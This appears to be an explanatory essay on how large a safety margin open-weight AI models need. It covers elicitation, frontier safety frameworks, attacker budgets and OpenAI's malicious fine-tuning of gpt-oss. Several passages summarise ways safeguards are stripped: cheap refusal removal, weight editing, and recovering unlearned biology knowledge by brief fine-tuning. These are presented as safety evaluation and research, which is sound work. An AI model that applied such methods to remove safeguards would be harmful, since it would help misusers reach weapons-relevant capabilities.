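# Capability margins for open-weight AI models that anyone can fine-tune and build on

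## What a capability margin is and what publishing the weights changes

A capability margin is the gap an AI developer keeps between a model's measured dangerous abilities and the level at which it would require stronger safeguards or withhold the model. Some developers call it a safety buffer. Developers keep one because tests miss some of what a model can do and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training. How large the margin needs to be depends a good deal on whether the developer still controls every copy of the model.

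A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers set these numbers through a long and expensive training run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to those servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

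Someone who has the weights can raise a model's performance in two main ways, by fine-tuning it or by building a scaffold around it. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on new data or rewards. It can teach the model a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A scaffold is software that leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way to divide work between several copies. AI systems can help design scaffolds by proposing and testing variants, which is called automated agent search. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, whether through fine-tuning, scaffolds or better prompts.

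The other end of the margin is the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's public commitment on testing and guarding its models, defined it as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which existing safeguards are no longer enough. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, has similar "critical capability levels", including the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations.

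These are descriptions in words, and no test measures them directly. A developer picks tasks that stand in for the ability, runs the model on them, and judges how far the results fall short. When the threshold is also vague, the margin is uncertain at both ends. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

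### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task under test has shown that it can do the task, assuming the answer had not leaked into its training data. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the prompt, tools and number of attempts that the testers used. Testers cannot try every prompt and scaffold, and people will invent new ones after the test. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do at tasks of that kind. It is not a lower bound on real-world harm, since a test task may well be easier than the real thing, but a developer who wants to show that a model sits *below* a threshold has to worry mainly about ability that the test failed to bring out.

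Refusals can cause this error. A model with safety training may decline a question about pathogens, score zero on it, and still be able to answer after light fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore committed in 2024 to testing versions without harmlessness training and to doing at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals. It also committed to accounting for the scaffolds and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

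Anthropic fell short of this commitment in the policy's first year. In a review of that year, included in its public history of the policy, the company admits that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning) (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team said more bluntly that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the thresholds were far enough away that better elicitation was unlikely to carry the models across them. On that account, the margin covered the missed ability, but the part used for this was no longer available to cover later gains.

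Google concedes in the April 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that others may work significantly harder to elicit a model's abilities than Google does when assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

### How margins work for closed models

For a closed model, the margin only has to last from one round of tests to the next. Google's 2024 framework is the clearest example. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms into one number; by Google's rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The tests were "early warning evaluations", easy enough that Google was confident a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold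 increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. This buffer matched the interval between tests, so a model that failed the early warning today should still be below the critical level at the next round.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, also had a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company changed both. It now required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or when six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The latest round had also finished three days late. The company replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts. The evaluations in one domain had never been designed to establish that buffer,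 and the company wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say with confidence how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic considered this tolerable as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. But its *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

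Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold or six-month trigger to decide when to test. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It adds a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Google's 2026 framework similarly ties assessments to the first outside deployment of a new frontier model and to later versions with material gains in ability. It keeps the buffer by using "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level between assessments. Google may test more often or adjust those thresholds if progress seems too fast for them.

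Both companies first used multiples and later relied on judgement. For open-weight models, the difference between the old rules' two triggers matters more than the multiples. The compute trigger mostly tracked the developer's own next, larger training run. Published weights don't change unless an outsider pays for more training, so the remaining concern is the other trigger, the slow build-up of fine-tuning methods, prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic measured that build-up in calendar months because, it said at the time, it did not yet have a metric for the size of the effect.

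European rules also include a margin. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice and supplying a safety framework to the EU AI Office. In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories undertake to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for error and change in three areas: the sources of risk (e.g. capabilities may improve after the assessment), the assessment itself (e.g. testers may under-elicit the model), and the safeguards (people may circumvent them or switch them off). The chapter gives no figure for the margin. Google's 2026 list of factors for judging the risk left after safeguards has close counterparts to the Code's points about sources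 of risk and safeguards.

The Code is meant for both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note, however, that it acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after an open release, and that it relies on safeguards before release, documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. A margin matters more under those conditions, and the Code lets the signatory decide how large it should be.

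### What publication takes away

All of these arrangements assume that the developer can act on the next test result. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, if a model turned out to need safeguards that were not ready, the company could block some responses, substitute a weaker model in one domain, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If that was not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and where the problem was security, it would delete the weights. For models above the threshold, it also planned to keep logs, quickly patch jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), call in law enforcement where appropriate, and limit versions with fewer safeguards to vetted users.

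After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still re-test the model with newer scaffolds. Thousands of other people can do the same, so an open-weight model probably gets more scrutiny than a closed one. But the developer loses most of its options for responding to a bad result. It can still warn governments and defenders, and apply the lesson to its next model.

Once the weights are public, a developer can still publish a corrected version, and responsible users will switch to it, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. The developer also loses most of its ability to monitor use, because it gets no logs from copies running on other people's hardware and has to rely on public reports and online posts. Losing this information also weakens the margin indirectly. Google uses what it learns after release to revise its risk assessments and safeguards, and with an open-weight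 model it would learn the least about users who have reason to hide what they do.

Once the weights are published, a developer can restrict their use mainly through the licence. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade it. Technical restrictions do little better, because whoever holds the weights can try to remove the restrictions with further training. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the red-teaming that the company's policy required, in which testers attack the safeguards as a misuser would.

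Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer can take down its download page, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on indefinitely. Its last chance to hold the model back is therefore just before publication. Closed developers can also hold models back before release, and sometimes do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported at the end of November that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Unlike an open-weight developer, a closed developer can also withdraw a model after releasing it.

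Closed models face a version of this problem if they are stolen. Anthropic's 2024 policy included headroom in case someone stole a model "in the months following testing" and built it up past a threshold, though the company said such effects were very difficult to estimate. Good security makes theft less likely, but publishing the weights guarantees that outsiders have the model, and they can keep improving it long after those first months.

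A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *m* be the margin, *e* the ability that the tests missed, and *g(t)* what fine-tuning and scaffolds can add in the *t* months after the test, all on one scale (which nobody yet has). The model stays below the threshold as long as

*m* > *e* + *g(t)*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests missed 5 points out of 100 and that new methods add 2 points a month. A closed developer that tests again after six months needs a margin of just over 17 points. When it retests, it can correct its estimate of *e* and tighten the safeguards if the margin has become too small. For an open-weight model, *t* lasts as long as the copies matter. That may be until the same people can get something better elsewhere, so that the old release adds little risk of its own, or until defences have made the ability harmless. The developer doesn't know either date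 when it publishes. If *t* is three years, the margin has to exceed 77 points, and very few models worth releasing would have a margin that large.

The result in that example depends mostly on the gains continuing at a steady 2 points a month. If the gains from a fixed set of weights flatten out, say at 20 points in all, a margin a little above 25 is enough for good. If they keep coming, any margin eventually runs out, and the developer can only hope that the copies have stopped mattering by then. Anyone who has to set or judge such a margin therefore needs to know whether any finite distance below the threshold can hold for as long as the copies of an open-weight model matter.

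## Saying what the margin must cover: can any finite margin be enough?

Whether a finite margin can be enough depends on what it must cover. No finite margin is enough against unlimited effort, largely regardless of the model. A finite margin can be enough against misusers with a stated amount of money, compute and skill over a stated number of years. If the comparison is with what misusers could do without the release, the margin only needs to last until other models and tools catch up. Two people can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its margin is enough, because one is thinking of unlimited effort and the other of a particular kind of misuser.

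### Why unlimited effort settles nothing

No finite margin can cover all possible fine-tuning, because fine-tuning has no natural stopping point. Someone who downloads a model can keep training it until the new training outweighs the original. With enough data, compute and skill, they can turn it into any model of that size and design that anyone knows how to build.

But neither does a file of random numbers, since every developer begins with random weights and trains them into a model. Let *C(w)* be the lowest cost of reaching the capability threshold from a given set of weights *w*, and *C*₀ the lowest cost of reaching it from random weights. Anyone can discard *w* and start again, so *C(w)* is never larger than *C*₀. If *C*₀ is finite, then *C(w)* is finite for every model ever released, including those that can barely write a sentence. We therefore can't use an argument from unlimited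 effort to distinguish a reckless release from a harmless one.

The ratio *C(w)*/*C*₀ compares the cost of reaching the threshold from the released weights with the cost of reaching it from random weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that starting from random weights costs $100 million. A release that lowers this to $90 million helps a misuser very little, but one that lowers it to $50,000 lets far more people afford it. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to set the goal of a defence. The goal is a model that stays useful for ordinary tasks but needs so much data or compute to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary "would rather start from scratch".

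Later work on such defences mostly leaves out attackers who can start from scratch. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, exclude anyone with the budget to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on an existing model's outputs). *Gradient Immunity* (2026) explains that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model, which makes protecting the released one less relevant.

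The exclusion is also logically necessary. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes two standards for a defence. "Strong resistance" means that no number of training steps takes the model past the defender's limit on harmfulness. "Weak resistance" means that passing the limit takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. An attacker who holds the weights and has unlimited compute can overwrite them with random numbers and train a new model, so no weights could be strongly resistant to that attacker. The paper avoids the problem by assuming a compute budget too small for training from scratch, and leaves attackers with larger budgets to be addressed by controls on computing power. A follow-up, *Representation Noising* (2024), defines a viable defence by the weaker standard alone, requiring that the attack take more steps than the attacker has the time or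 compute to run.

Scaffolds raise the same difficulty, because a scaffold can call other models. If it passes all the hard steps to a stronger model, the combined system can do whatever the stronger model is willing to do, even if the released model contributes almost nothing. Misusers may well build such combinations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that they will have both weaker open-weight models without guardrails and stronger proprietary models with substantial safety training. But a scaffold around random weights could also forward every question to the stronger model, so attributing everything the combination can do to the release would again make every model look equally dangerous. A fair assessment would count only the difference that the released model makes, for example by doing the steps that the stronger model refuses.

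### The margin against what misusers would have anyway

Comparing the release with starting from scratch, or with the same scaffold minus the released model, is a way to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what is possible with the models and tools already available (the baseline). Let *T*ᵣ be the date when misusers could reach the threshold with the help of the release, allowing for all later gains, and *T*ᵦ the date when the same misusers could reach it without that help. By this standard, the margin is large enough if *T*ᵣ is no earlier than *T*ᵦ. If *T*ᵣ is earlier, the release brings the danger forward by *T*ᵦ − *T*ᵣ. From *T*ᵦ onward, the danger would exist even without the release.

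A finite margin can satisfy this condition if the baseline catches up, and there is some reason to expect that it will. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Over time, a given level of performance costs less to train, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given sum buys higher performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

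These costs fell by half an order of magnitude a year for GPT-3 and by somewhat more for the classifier. At that pace, an actor who now has a hundredth of the budget needed to reach a fixed level would reach it in about four years on the same budget. The figures are old, and they describe the cost of matching an earlier model, which may be a poor guide to the cost of reaching a dangerous threshold for the first time. Still, they make it unlikely that a margin of this kind would have to last for ever.

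The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), already applies a baseline test in a related area, protection against model theft. It exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model against theft if at least one model with better capabilities is already available for download. The result of such a test depends heavily on which models and tools the baseline includes.

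### Whose budget?

To claim that a margin holds against a stated budget, the developer has to state one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, offer a starting point. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It sorts the people who might use a powerful open-weight model into four tiers:

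- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They run the model in existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways round the safeguards.
- Skilled developers have the compute of a single server and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models, including LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights as they are.
- Professional teams have the engineers to fine-tune the whole model, edit it, build agents around it and optimise the complete system.
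- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and compute on the scale of a developer's own team.

The tiers have no dollar figures, so a developer would have to supply them. A natural next step would be to identify which tier the likely misusers belong to and set the margin for that tier. A lone extremist, for example, might count as an ordinary user or at most a skilled developer.

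This approach fails when someone republishes a modified model. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download and run. Those users pay only to run the model, because the team has already paid for the training. A defence that raises the cost of harmful fine-tuning to $1 million therefore stops a lone misuser only until somebody with $1 million publishes their version, and that person may have no harmful purpose. The defence should be judged against the budget of the most capable actor who is willing to share a modified model.

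This has limits, because a team that keeps its work secret helps only itself, and a very large model is expensive to run even if it is cheap to download. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of deliberate misuse of the largest models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because these models require so much compute and expertise. That gives some protection against the lower tiers, though less each year as computing gets cheaper.

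Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. This is prudent, but it again comes close to assuming unlimited effort. The budget for the top tier needs a cap, because an actor with resources "comparable to a developer team" may be able to train a similar model from scratch, and for that actor the release saves money but makes nothing new possible.

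The European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act contain a threshold that could serve as a cap on the modifier's compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission set the threshold to assign obligations, but it does mark a point at which the modifier's own contribution has become substantial. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a generous cap, more than thirty times the compute at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. Yet using all of it would raise the total training compute by only 0.12 orders of magnitude. A modifier who stays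 under the cap and still makes the model much more dangerous must have got most of the gain from well-chosen data and better methods.

A fixed budget in dollars also buys more over time. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition performance every nine months. If both rates carried over to fine-tuning, $1 million would go about 45 times as far after three years. Anyone stating an attacker's budget should therefore specify which year's prices and methods it assumes.

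Finally, attackers choose their budget after the release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued a harmful fine-tuning attack on models with defences against it, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release. They conclude that resistance at one budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer defence, which slows harmful fine-tuning but fails under more training passes or larger steps.

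For a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo the slowdown with compute that grows only linearly with the size of the model. In their experiments, the attacker's compute rose with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so each tenfold strengthening required about the same amount of extra compute. These results are about removing safeguards, and a margin must also cover new skill, but they suggest a precaution that applies to both. A developer who has tested at the assumed compute budget should also test at ten times that budget. Zloczower and colleagues cite a similar point from research on adversarial attacks on classifiers, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

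A claim about a margin might then read: "This model will stay below the threshold until the end of 2029 against a professional team that spends up to $1 million a year at 2026 prices and publishes its results." Outsiders can check such a claim and prove it wrong if it is. It would fit in the report that the EU's Code requires for a new model, which must set out the safety margins and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the case for release would no longer hold.

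### When gains overtake the margin

With a budget fixed, the remaining unknown is how gains build up over time. Once that is specified, the earlier inequality, *m* > *e* + *g(t)*, gives the date when the margin runs out. The numbers in the following example are invented. The margin, *M*, is in factors of ten of effective compute, so a margin of 1 means that a model with ten times the effective compute would just reach the threshold. On this scale, the sixfold buffer that Google once used is 0.78.

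Suppose that outsiders can gain 0.5 on the day of release, through ability that the tests missed and methods that people already know, and that new methods then add 0.4 a year. The gains reach the threshold after (1 − 0.5)/0.4 = 1.25 years with *M* = 1, and after 3.75 years with *M* = 2. The table adds some other rates and shapes.

| Margin *M* | Total gain after *t* years | Gains reach the threshold after |
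|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.4*t* | 1.25 years |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.4*t* | 3.75 years |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.2*t* | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.8*t* | 0.63 years |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.8(1 − e^−*t*) | 0.98 years |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.8(1 − e^−*t*) | never (gains level off at 1.3) |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.4(1 − e^−*t*) | never (gains level off at 0.9) |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.4 log₁₀(1 + *t*) | 17 years |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.4 log₁₀(1 + *t*) | about 5,600 years |

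Doubling the margin tripled the time it lasted, because half of the smaller margin was used up on the first day. For the same reason, underestimating the gain available at release can lead to a large overestimate of how long a margin will last. If the gain is really 0.7, a margin of 1 lasts nine months instead of fifteen. If it is 1 or more, someone could push the model over the threshold on the day of release.

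The yearly rate matters even more when the margin has to last. To hold for five years, *M* must be 1.5 if gains come at 0.2 a year, 2.5 at 0.4 and 4.5 at 0.8. The released model would then have to be below the threshold by a factor of about 30, 300 or 30,000 in effective compute. A developer who estimates the rate at 0.4, but could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, therefore faces a thousandfold range in how far below the threshold the model must be.

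The shape of the curve can matter even more, and early observations may mislead about it. The gains that level off at 1.3 start at 0.8 a year, twice the steady rate of 0.4, so after six months they have reached 0.81 while the steady gains have reached only 0.7. Anyone extrapolating from those six months would worry more about the gains that level off. They would be right to do so if the margin were 1, because those gains reach that threshold first, but not if it were 2, because those gains never get that far.

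The logarithmic rows show why a margin can be enough even when gains have no ceiling. These gains never stop, but each further 0.4 takes ten times as long as the one before, so a margin of 2 lasts longer than anyone could reasonably worry about. Given unlimited time, both logarithmic and steady gains would exceed any finite margin, but the difference between them matters a great deal to someone deciding on a release.

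All these dates also depend on knowing where the threshold lies on the scale. If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly, as Anthropic has acknowledged, a developer may misjudge *M* itself, and even a careful estimate of later gains won't correct that mistake.

### Many people searching at once

The curves above treat the outside world as one searcher, but thousands of people may work on a popular release, and the margin has to cover the best result that reaches a misuser. Suppose that *n* people each make one independent attempt to improve the model, and that their gains follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with spread σ. The chance that an attempt beats the average by more than *x*σ falls roughly as e^(−*x*²/2), so around *n* · e^(−*x*²/2) of the attempts will do so. The best one lies near the point where that number has dropped to one, which gives

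best of *n* ≈ average + σ√(2 ln *n*).

For 100 attempts this is about 3.0σ above the average, and for a million about 5.3σ. (The formula runs slightly high. Exact calculation gives about 2.5σ and 4.9σ.)

So ten thousand times as many attempts add only 2.2σ. A developer can therefore remove much of the risk from outsiders by searching hard before release. If σ is 0.1 in the invented example, and the developer made 100 attempts and counted the best one as the gain available at release, a million outsiders would find about 0.22 more, or a little over six months of ordinary progress at 0.4 a year. If the developer had instead found its 0.5 with a single average attempt, the million would add about 0.5 and use up nearly all that was left of a margin of 1.

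This comforting result depends on the normal distribution's thin tail, which makes very large gains extremely rare. The next table compares the normal distribution with two others of the same spread. For those two, it shows the level that one attempt in *n* exceeds on average.

| Distribution of gains between attempts | Best of 100, above the average | Best of a million, above the average |
|---|---|---|
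| Normal | 3.0σ | 5.3σ |
| Exponential (each further step up is equally improbable) | 3.6σ | 12.8σ |
| Power law (chance of a gain above *x* falls as 1/*x*³) | 3.6σ | 114σ |

The exponential and the power law give the same answer after 100 attempts but differ by a factor of nine after a million, so a developer can't count on 100 attempts of its own to show which one applies. With σ at 0.1, the power law would put the best of a million attempts more than eleven factors of ten above the average, which is absurd for any fixed set of weights. Some ceiling must cut the tail off before that. If the tail is heavy, the size of the margin needed therefore depends on the ceiling, and the number of searchers affects only how soon someone reaches it.

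The assumption that results are independent can be wrong, and the margin needed may then be smaller or larger. People who work on the same model read the same papers, use the same tools and run into the same limits. If three quarters of the variance in their results comes from such common causes, only the remaining quarter varies from person to person, and the best of a million results lies 2.6σ above the common level instead of 5.3σ. But the common level itself may be higher than expected. If the model has more capability than the developer realised, nearly everyone who works on it will find it, so having few searchers gives no protection.

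Searchers must also be able to tell which attempt worked best, because extra attempts help less if they can't. A programmer can run a benchmark to see which of a thousand scaffolds writes the best code, but a misuser who wants help with a biological weapon has no such benchmark and may have to rely on general tests of scientific skill.

Republication increases *n*. Because people freely publish fine-tuned versions and scaffolds, a misuser can choose from the results of everyone who shares, nearly all of whom have ordinary purposes, rather than only from their own attempts. A professional team that releases its work also gives the next team a better place to start.

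That last possibility is the most serious departure from independence. The formula describes people who all start from the same model and search once. Ten thousand such attempts reach about 4.3σ. Suppose the attempts are instead split into ten rounds of a thousand, and each round starts from the best result of the previous one. If every round offers the same spread of gains, each adds about 3.7σ, for a total of about 37σ from the same number of attempts, without a heavy tail. Real searches are likely to find less in each round than in the one before. But automated agent search does work in rounds like these, so for scaffolds the margin depends above all on how quickly the gains shrink from round to round.

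## Measuring what others could reach by fine-tuning

A developer that searches thoroughly for a model's capabilities before release leaves fewer for outsiders to discover. To find the capabilities that fine-tuning could add, it fine-tunes the model as an attacker would. The developer decides what resources an attacker would have, trains away the model's refusals, trains the model further in a dangerous field and gives it tools. The developer then tests the result on tasks kept out of the training, and compares the scores with the capability threshold and with other models' scores.

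OpenAI measured what others could reach by fine-tuning gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before it released them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the procedure malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third field that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from the threshold there and didn't expect a little more training to close the gap.

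### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), and can collect training data in the harmful field. (In RL, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.) The attacker has a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker corresponds to a professional team, or slightly more, in the tiers that Tse and colleagues use.

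OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods. These were probably better than those a real attacker with the same money would have had in 2025.

The assumption leaves out better-funded actors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider them. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The study therefore doesn't cover republished models, which can let someone with almost no budget misuse a better-funded team's work.

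### Removing refusals

Refusals are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, but that highly motivated misusers are the concern.

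For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Gryphon Free Response is a biology test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the experts. A developer that had tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the margin was wide.

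The mistake gets worse as models get larger. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their safeguards in two families, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, though the questions themselves are mostly harmless. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

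Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, so the product stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often. Models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. A developer who tested only safeguarded versions of ever larger models would therefore see almost no increase in the product while the models' underlying ability kept growing.

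The measure probably understates that growth. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If we correct for guessing, the share of answers a model knows doubles, from about 40% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest, whereas raw accuracy rises by only about half. But as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them, and the product would then be too high. They also studied only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

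They found that fine-tuning the refusals away usually made the answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. A different method, which edits the weights without any training, removed the refusals with little loss of quality. A tester who uses only one method may therefore damage the model and underestimate what a more careful attacker could get from it.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. If a model refuses none of the test tasks, testers have no refusals to remove, and an ordinary capability test already measures what a misuser gets on the first day.

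### Recovering hidden knowledge and adding new skill

Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. The usual check is whether the model can still answer questions about what was removed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should also change the model's weights or its internal activations. They compare this with structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load.

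One study used eight unlearning methods to produce 65 versions of Llama 3 8B and attacked each version in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model. The original model scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples brought most of these versions back to between 57% and 71%. For six of the eight methods, a single training step recovered more than 25 percentage points. The one method that resisted fine-tuning had also left the model barely fluent.

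A developer can also use a short fine-tuning run to roughly estimate how much future prompt attacks could recover, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran private prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65.

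The short runs mostly recovered what the model had known before, which limits what they can show. On the original Llama model, which had nothing to recover, the best tampering attack raised the score by one point and the best prompt attack raised it by five. Short runs are good for finding ability that ordinary tests missed (the *e* in the earlier inequality), but to measure how much new skill an attacker could add, a developer has to train the model in the dangerous field itself, with far more data. Che and colleagues also tested only one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

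### What the biology training achieved

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it with RL on a mixture of public, in-house and synthetic data about biology. They then ran four tests and compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI tested a version of o3 with its refusals removed.

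| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting (know-how that is hard to find in writing) | 80% | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 54% | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | lower | no clear difference from the three tested |
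| TroubleshootingBench (errors in protocols that are not online) | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | lower | clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically to improve this skill. Using more computation on each question, by generating many answers and taking the most common one, didn't help either.

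OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The comparison omits Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the strongest open-weight models of the time, because they came out after SecureBio had finished.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models. This biases the comparison against gpt-oss, since fine-tuning might have improved the others too, and makes the finding of a small marginal risk more believable. Without browsing or malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss had at least one open-weight competitor at or near its level on most of the tests. But the bias doesn't help us judge how close gpt-oss is to the threshold, because that depends on its own capabilities and not on those of other models.

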